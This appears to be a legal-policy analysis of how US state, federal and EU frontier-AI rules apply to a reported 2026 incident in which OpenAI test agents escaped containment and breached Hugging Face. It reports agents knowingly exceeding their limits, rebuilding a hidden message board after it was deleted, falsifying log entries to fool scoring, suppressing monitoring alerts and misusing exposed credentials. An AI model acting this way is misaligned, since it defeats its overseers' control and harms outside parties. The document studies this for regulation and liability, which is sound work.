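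AISI has also measured how often a model attacks something it was not asked to attack, which its earlier cyber range tests did not show. In September it reported a simulation with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again without the filters that block hacking. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside its assignment and completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's account of the results. Every target was simulated, so the result is evidence of what the model tends to do under those conditions and does not count as a real incident.

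### Three kinds of failure

People caused part of the problem in Anthropic's tests by leaving open a connection that should have been closed. A model in a misconfigured test may reach a real company's systems without getting past any barrier. The resulting break-in can still be an unsupervised cyberattack under the state definition. It is harder to say that the model evaded its developer's control, unless breaking an instruction to stay inside the exercise counts as evasion.

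A model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one. Suppose a tester tells an agent to break into a fictional hospital, but the web address in the exercise belongs to a real one. The agent follows its instructions, and its written reasoning describes the hospital as part of the game. Patients could still be harmed, even though the agent stayed within the limits it was given. Because the acts don't define "cyberattack", the developer could argue that this was an accident rather than an attack. The argument would be stronger if the agent had taken money. The acts cover theft only if the same conduct would be theft by a human, and a person who honestly thinks the money is fake normally lacks the intent to steal.

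The Hugging Face attack was different because agents recorded that they were exceeding their limits and carried on. This is the hardest failure to fix. A tester can fix others by closing an open connection or telling a model clearly which targets are real. But if a model treats a limit as an obstacle, it may look for another route when one is closed. OpenAI's experience suggests this. In early July, it blocked the flaws that agents had used to take over the package service and deleted the agents' messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents had a new message board within about a day.

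Most real incidents will have mixed causes. OpenAI's agents knew the limits, but the company had also given them impossible exercises and a shared service they could use to communicate.

### Does the Hugging Face attack fit the state definition?

OpenAI says its internal prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the table is based on the assumption that both are large enough for the state laws to cover.

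| Element of the definition | What happened | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human oversight | OpenAI's staff started the test but didn't know about the attack while it was happening | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and ran commands there | Yes |
| Evasion of control | Agents got out of an isolated test environment | Yes |
| Material contribution | Agents found the way in and carried out the attack | Yes |
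| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported deaths, injuries or losses on that scale | No |

None of OpenAI's security staff was directing or following the attack on Hugging Face. They were monitoring the research environment and investigated several alerts, which would be OpenAI's best argument that there was oversight. The agents supervised one another to some extent, since one of them sent out hundreds of assignments, but the definition requires human oversight. No one at OpenAI knowingly stopped the attack. A large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, shut down at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

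Reading the logs afterwards would not have been meaningful oversight either, and the logs were not fully reliable. Agents had developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI gave them, all apparently small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring rather than people. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a developer that uses such logs to supervise its agents would need to know which is right.

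There is little doubt about the cyberattack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That could affect whether anyone is liable, but the definition concerns the model's conduct, not the company's intent.

Hugging Face's own vulnerabilities and users who left their credentials exposed also contributed to the break-in. That doesn't make the agents' contribution immaterial, just as a hospital's outdated server wouldn't make an attacker's contribution immaterial. The definition isn't limited to deployed models, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI never planned to release the prototype.

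### Why modest damage doesn't settle the question

The acts define a catastrophic *risk*, not a catastrophe, so the last row of the table doesn't decide the matter. Such a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. If two airliners miss each other by fifty metres, nobody is injured, but the airlines can't claim afterwards that a collision was unforeseeable. Separate definitions determine whether a developer must report such an incident.

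OpenAI had warnings before July. On 26 June agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the shared package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and its improvised message board but saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and shut it down. Staff then discovered the takeover, repaired the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

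After July, no developer of a comparable model can plausibly claim that an unsupervised attack on an outside company was unforeseeable. OpenAI now tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and calls attacks by groups of agents "a credible near-term threat".

It is much less clear that the incident makes the risk of a catastrophe material. That risk depends on how likely a developer's agents are to attack an outside system, and how likely such an attack is to cause damage above the harm threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer had put the first probability at 10% a year and the second at one in 1,000, making its yearly risk of a catastrophe one in 10,000. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might persuade it to raise the first figure to 50%, which would make the overall risk one in 2,000. Its estimate would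 then be five times higher, even though it had learned little about how likely an attack is to cause that much damage.

The evidence on that second probability is mixed. The agents were trying to get information, and destroying Hugging Face's systems would not have helped. Some also showed restraint. But agents in the same tests replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's package service with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the substitute. A similar substitution in software that thousands of companies download could do far more damage than the theft of five datasets.

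Wijk and colleagues could not settle whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, which is close to what a regulator would most want to know. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The first claim is easy to accept, but whether there will be another warning before a disaster depends on how likely agents are to do something more harmful, which nobody has measured.

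### Does a hacking test say anything about ordinary use?

All these incidents happened in or around tests, and in most of them a model had been told to hack something. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible exercises, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. Customers don't normally use models this way. The products they buy also have filters against hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds and, in some cases, a second model that reviews risky actions. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym exercises with the instructions and software from its products, it found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the exercise could fall by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

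This is a good reason not to use the test results as estimates of everyday risk. The agents in the Hugging Face case had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, among many others looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of agents in an ordinary office would join an attack.

The reply is weaker as an argument that ordinary use is safe, because OpenAI found similar behaviour in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The agents ran into problems such as missing files and broken tools, which also come up every day in the tasks customers give models. On 8 May an agent that couldn't open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through the package service to reach the internet. Five days later another agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to search for a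 missing protein database file. A third agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

A hundredfold reduction may also leave many incidents if enough people use the model. If one agent in 100 broke into an outside system under test conditions, a reduction of that size would leave one in 10,000, or 100 break-ins over a million long tasks. The starting rate for ordinary work is unknown and probably much lower. OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them.

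When a developer applies the state definition, it can count on product safeguards to reduce the risk from deployment, but they don't reduce the risk from its own tests if it switches them off. A company that measures how well its models can hack therefore has to treat the test as a possible source of catastrophic risk.

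## What must a developer do about a risk that meets the definition?

A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing the risk, follow the plan, summarise its findings when it releases a model, and tell the state about certain incidents. California, New York and Illinois don't ban the release of a dangerous model. The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed the ban. European officials can order a model off the market, and two bills in Congress would let American officials suspend one.

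### One risk, from the plan to the penalty

Suppose a large developer's new model takes over a practice network without help. The developer's staff conclude that a customer's agent, left unsupervised for a weekend, could disable all the hospitals in a region that run the same outdated software, causing losses above the harm threshold.

In California, the company should already have a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. For the hospital risk, the company might choose a score on a cyber range as its threshold and promise that any model above it will have a filter that blocks attack commands. California doesn't prescribe the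 score or the filter, but the company must keep its promises.

A developer can change its framework, but it must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. For example, it can drop a filter that annoys paying customers if it explains why. New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's regulator may therefore find it easier to reject a vague document.

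At or before release, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of the hospital risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system card or model card that companies usually publish with a new model can serve as this report. The developer may remove details that would help an attacker, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

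Because staff may use a model for months before customers do, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York requires its regulator to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public.

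| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred | Same as New York |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose within 24 hours | Disclose within 24 hours | Disclose within 24 hours |
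| Disclosure statement identifying the developer | None | Renew every two years | Renew every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Sources give different start dates for the Illinois act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the framework and audit duties start a year after the act takes effect. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2027. The law firm Cooley gives 2028 as the date for the whole act, probably because the heaviest duties start then.

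The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. A developer that chose a careless threshold for hospital attacks but otherwise met its duties could pass the audit. The auditor must explain any failures and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

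Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. In California, these apply to missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the framework. A developer is not penalized for a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of that revenue, though several violations would cost more. California and New York also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but their main penalty provisions cover only large developers.

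Few models are large enough to be covered by these laws today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will be large enough by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer can't avoid the laws by moving its offices, because they also apply to companies elsewhere if people in the three states can use their models.

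### How companies turn the definition into tests

A developer can't test directly for a "material" risk, so its framework has to describe model abilities that the developer can test for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy that does this for hacking.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

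The test in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is whether a model gives enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something to investigate, but set no formal threshold that required particular safeguards. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law, with tiers of capability for risks including cyber offence.

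| Policy | What it looks for | Does it cover AI-assisted attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removal of limits on the scale of attacks | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits or new attacks against well-defended systems with little or no human help | Only if the model could also do the work alone |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift in high-impact attacks | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks | Yes |

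These policies cover many AI-assisted attacks that the state definition omits. If a criminal directs every step of an attack and uses a model to write exploits ten times faster, Google DeepMind would count that uplift, but the attack would probably fall outside the state cyber clause.

The law might still cover that attack if the company has promised to guard against it. California penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a promise in that document to restrict help for human hackers looks enforceable. The company's lawyers could argue that the act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that anything else in the document is voluntary. A developer can avoid this dispute by putting promises that go beyond catastrophic risk in a separate policy, which is roughly how Anthropic divides its two documents.

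Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold. OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and that month it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for hacking, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI restricted the full abilities to a small group of testers.

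The designation is a judgement about what Astra can do, not a finding that releasing it creates a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. OpenAI could argue that its restrictions make a disaster too unlikely for the risk to be material. It would have a much harder time arguing that a disastrous attack was beyond the model's ability.

OpenAI also can't rely on its own definition of severe harm to comply with state law. Its 2025 framework defined the term as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that disabled 20 hospitals and destroyed $2 billion of property would fall far below that level but exceed the harm threshold in all three states.

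### What is a critical safety incident?

The three states require developers to report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of these events:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
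- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Deception is the only trigger that does not require actual harm. If an agent enters a hospital's network, copies every patient record and leaves, the developer has lost control of it but does not have to report this under the loss-of-control trigger. The same loss of control becomes reportable if the hospital's laboratory fails and a patient is injured as a result.

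California's legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists limiting some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm" among the amendments made in response to the bill's opponents. The change spares officials many reports about agents that briefly exceeded their permissions. But it excludes many near misses, which could help a developer prevent the next attack. The Institute for Law & AI argues that evidence from real incidents can settle political and factual disagreements in a field that has no agreed best practice yet.

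### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Politico reached much the same conclusion, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack met the threshold.

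Snow was right about the triggers that require harm, since nobody reported an injury, a death or losses near $1 billion. Snow was less clearly right about the trigger for deception. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records, apparently to fool automated scoring. A scoring program checks an agent's answers, so deceiving it may not amount to subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring". But a lawyer could argue that the scorer was also meant to catch cheating, which would make it a control.

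The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, and deception is different behaviour. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult because the false entries that investigators found looked like small trials.

Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the attack. His statement is the best public evidence of the state's position that summer, but he made it at a hearing, and it isn't a court's interpretation of the statute.

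A later discovery looks closer to the deception trigger. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The public can't tell whether the company filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised report on incidents.

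California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since obtained information that SB 53's incident rules did not require OpenAI to report. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. SB 53 required OpenAI to report an incident only if it injured somebody, caused catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the law covers.

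The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". That doesn't contradict Snow, because a foreseeable risk may not lead to an incident that a company must report. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. One useful change would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if the access causes no injury. The duty would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the many occasions when an agent only breaks a rule inside its own test.

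### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model that explains why its systemic risks are acceptable. The states don't require developers to show that a risk is acceptable.

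The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm and run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

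The category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't require an injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits it better than it fits any of the state triggers. The rules may not have covered most of the agents in that attack, because they ran on an unreleased prototype, but a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack within days of connecting it with its own test.

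Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, or require a developer to reduce a risk, so the European duties go well beyond disclosure.

### Verification and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

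The FRONTIER Act would add a judgement about safety to the disclosure duties. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit, much as Illinois does. Very large developers, which over the preceding 36 months had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

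The federal verifier would ask whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. In the hospital case, an Illinois auditor would check whether the promised filter was running, while the federal verifier would also have to decide whether a filter was enough. The verifier could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

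The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. The developer could demand a speedy hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

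The bill's list of critical safety incidents also looks wider than the states' lists. The bill's summary includes "loss of control" without requiring an injury. If the bill's text matches the summary, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

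Despite its timing, the bill would probably not cover the attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. The bill's supporters could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but the exclusion gives OpenAI a strong counterargument.

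Some exclusion for testing is justified, because a company that tries to make its model misbehave will often succeed, and a duty to report every success would discourage it from testing. But the exclusion should cover only what happens inside the test environment. If an agent breaks into a copy of a hospital's network, the test has worked as planned, but breaking into the real hospital's network causes the same harm as if a customer's agent had done it.

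As of 26 November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. It would not cover some developers that state laws cover, because it applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

### How federal law would displace state duties

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the three states' existing acts as targets, although the word "new" could mean that the bill spares them.

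The developer in the hospital example would then have sent its incident reports to Commerce instead of three state offices. Illinois could no longer have required its own audit, although the federal bill includes one. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties. The bill would have preserved generally applicable law, so California could probably still have brought its nuisance and unfair competition claims against OpenAI.

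Trahan's November outline would preserve more protective state rules and displace weaker ones. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would survive if the federal deadline were longer. This would protect people in stricter states, but officials would have to compare the laws duty by duty, and it isn't always obvious which is stricter. A state rule with a short deadline but a narrow definition of an incident might be more protective than the federal rule in some cases and less protective in others.

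California and New York already let their agencies accept federal incident reporting if the federal standards are equivalent or stricter. New York would still ask for a copy of each report. The states could therefore avoid much of the duplication without giving up their own laws.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would also override certain state laws, according to CNA. In June the company had argued that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law. The two positions would be consistent if the draft counts as a strong law.

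### A suspension without a catastrophic-risk law

In June 2026, without needing any of these bills, the US government imposed an export restriction that led Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Export controls let officials restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners on grounds such as national security. They can apply even inside the United States, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export. A company that can't verify every customer's nationality may therefore have to switch its model off for everyone.

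Officials can restrict exports without meeting the conditions in the state definition, so they need not show that a single incident could injure more than 50 people or that a model might attack without human oversight. They could act because a foreign hacker might direct the model himself, a kind of attack that the state cyber clause probably omits.

That flexibility makes export controls quick to use in an emergency, but it also leaves developers largely unsure what would satisfy the government. The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection through written findings, time limits and court review. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a future administration might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival state.

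Anthropic's draft sets stricter limits on who may halt a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to do so, and no other federal department or official could suspend a model. A judge might prevent a poorly justified order, but would need to decide quickly if AI agents were already attacking hospitals.

### Can disclosure prevent an attack?

A company does not make a hospital safer by describing the risk to it on a website, and the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for critics of the state laws on this point. California's act had been in force for six months, and OpenAI had published a safety framework long before that, yet the agents still got out.

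Published safety frameworks are often too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies promised to act "as appropriate" or said they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law.

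The scored documents were written before most of the legal duties began, and some of the scoring criteria are stricter than any statute. Companies may also behave better than they promise in their documents. But a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable.

Developers can also change their frameworks easily. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, warned that many developers were quietly weakening their safety commitments, according to KQED. The state laws make this harder to do quietly but don't prevent it. In September, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws asked the companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, with independent checks, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish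 safety pact* (2026)).

A published promise can become evidence, which is the best reply to the critics. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public about secure test environments and constant monitoring. Those claims rely on older laws and remain unproven, but they would be much harder to make against a company that had never described its safeguards. SB 53 adds a direct penalty for a developer that violates its own framework, so a prosecutor doesn't also have to prove that anyone was harmed.

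Audits could strengthen the evidence. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators and end up in litigation. Executives therefore have a reason to fix a weak test environment before an auditor describes it. Their lawyers also have a reason to keep the company's promises vague, because a breach of a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to prove.

Employees can provide evidence that a company wouldn't volunteer. California protects staff whose jobs cover critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer in such a job who saw agents take over a package service could use these protections before anyone outside the company was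 attacked, if the engineer reasonably believed the takeover posed such a danger.

A disclosure law therefore prevents more when the developer's promises are specific. A promise such as "We maintain robust isolation" would have given a regulator little to enforce in July 2026. A promise to stop every hacking test within an hour of an agent taking over a shared service would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. None of the three state laws required OpenAI to make that promise.

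## Who is liable under ordinary law when AI is used in a hack?

A person who hacks a computer with an AI model's help commits the same crimes as one who hacks without it. Liability is harder to assign when an AI agent attacks unsupervised, because US hacking law punishes intentional break-ins and nobody may have intended this one. The victim's best claim is then usually negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. No court appears to have ruled on whether a company must pay for a break-in that its agent carried out on its own.

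### The human attacker

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Other offences cover damaging a computer and threatening damage to extort money. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so encrypting a hospital's laboratory records counts even if no machine breaks.

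The attacker in the hospital story commits all of these offences. He knew the hospital hadn't given him access, and the chatbot's correction of his exploit makes no difference. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, considers it clearly criminal for a person to knowingly use a previously unknown flaw to break in, and finds the question difficult only when the actor is an autonomous agent.

Someone who launches an agent to commit a hack and leaves it alone probably commits a crime too. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread by itself through thousands of computers and made many of them unusable. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to get into computers without permission, even though he hadn't chosen the individual machines or wanted to damage them. The same reasoning fits a criminal who orders an agent to extort hospitals, but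 it fits less well if he only told the agent to make money and a jury believes he didn't expect it to hack anyone.

Authorisation is harder to judge when somebody already has a right to use the computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access if they enter files that are off limits to them, but not if they use permitted files for a bad purpose. If the hospital gives an agent an administrator's account and the agent deletes a database, there may be no unauthorised access. Using a password that somebody left exposed online is different, because finding a password doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

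Simple unauthorised access carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to five years if the hacker did it for financial gain. An attacker who intentionally damages a computer with malicious code, and knowingly or recklessly causes a death, can go to prison for life. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to hack (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026), though the order can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

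Section 1030(g) also lets victims sue. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can claim compensation from the violator if the conduct involves at least one of the following:

- Losses of at least $5,000 within a year.
- Actual or potential interference with somebody's medical care.
- Physical injury.
- A threat to public health or safety.
- Damage to a US government computer used for justice, defence or national security.

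Most companies use the $5,000 route. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating the attack and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while a service is down, so even a small clean-up often qualifies. By comparison, the property-damage limit in the state frontier laws is $1 billion. A victim who relies on the $5,000 route alone can recover only economic damages. A hospital whose laboratory stopped working could instead rely on the interference with medical care. In either case, it would have to sue within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage.

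A claim against the attacker is often worthless in practice. The attacker may be anonymous, live in a country that won't hand him over, or have spent the money, so victims have good reason to look for a company to sue.

### Can a developer break hacking law by accident?

A developer doesn't normally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when a stranger uses its model to hack a hospital. The hacker commits the crime, and the developer is guilty as an accomplice only if it means to help him commit it. The hospital also couldn't use section 1030(g), the CFAA's civil suit provision, to argue that the developer should have built a better filter, because that subsection bars claims under it for the negligent design of software. The bar doesn't affect claims under state negligence law.

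The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because OpenAI was running the agents itself. To show that OpenAI broke the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to prove that it "accessed" Hugging Face's computers and did so intentionally.

The first point has become somewhat easier. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user, and Amazon wanted to keep the assistant off its website. The court held that the assistant is a tool, and that the user had accessed Amazon's computers because the user's own browser had contacted them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises that this depended heavily on the product's design, in which Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

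If an agent is only a tool, a company can't blame it for a hack. OpenAI couldn't blame a customer either, because its own staff had started the test. But the Ninth Circuit's decision is narrow. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) reports that the judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and that they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that the court didn't rule out cases in which a developer controls its agent closely enough to have accessed a computer itself.

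Intent is the bigger obstacle. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could rely on an offence with a recklessness standard, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left the test environment with a route to the internet. But that offence applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then "recklessly causes damage", so the access must still be intentional. Switching off the safeguards may show that OpenAI took an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to break in.

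The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. They help a victim when the damage was unintended, but the access in both cases was intentional. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim to continue against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage, but the company had sent the update on purpose.

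Schneier asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the CFAA and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, since both were experiments that escaped. But Morris released his worm onto the public network, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. That defence will weaken if attacks continue. A company that repeats a test with the same poor isolation, after watching its agents break out several times, may find it hard to convince a jury that it didn't know what would happen.

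California's hacking law is a little broader. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. OpenAI arguably caused the access by starting the agents, but a plaintiff must still show that it did so knowingly. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under this law for much the same reasons it rejected Amazon's federal claim.

Since January 2026 California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). This helps victims because a company can't defend itself by treating its agent as an independent wrongdoer. But plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and if a statute requires knowledge, they have to show that a person had it.

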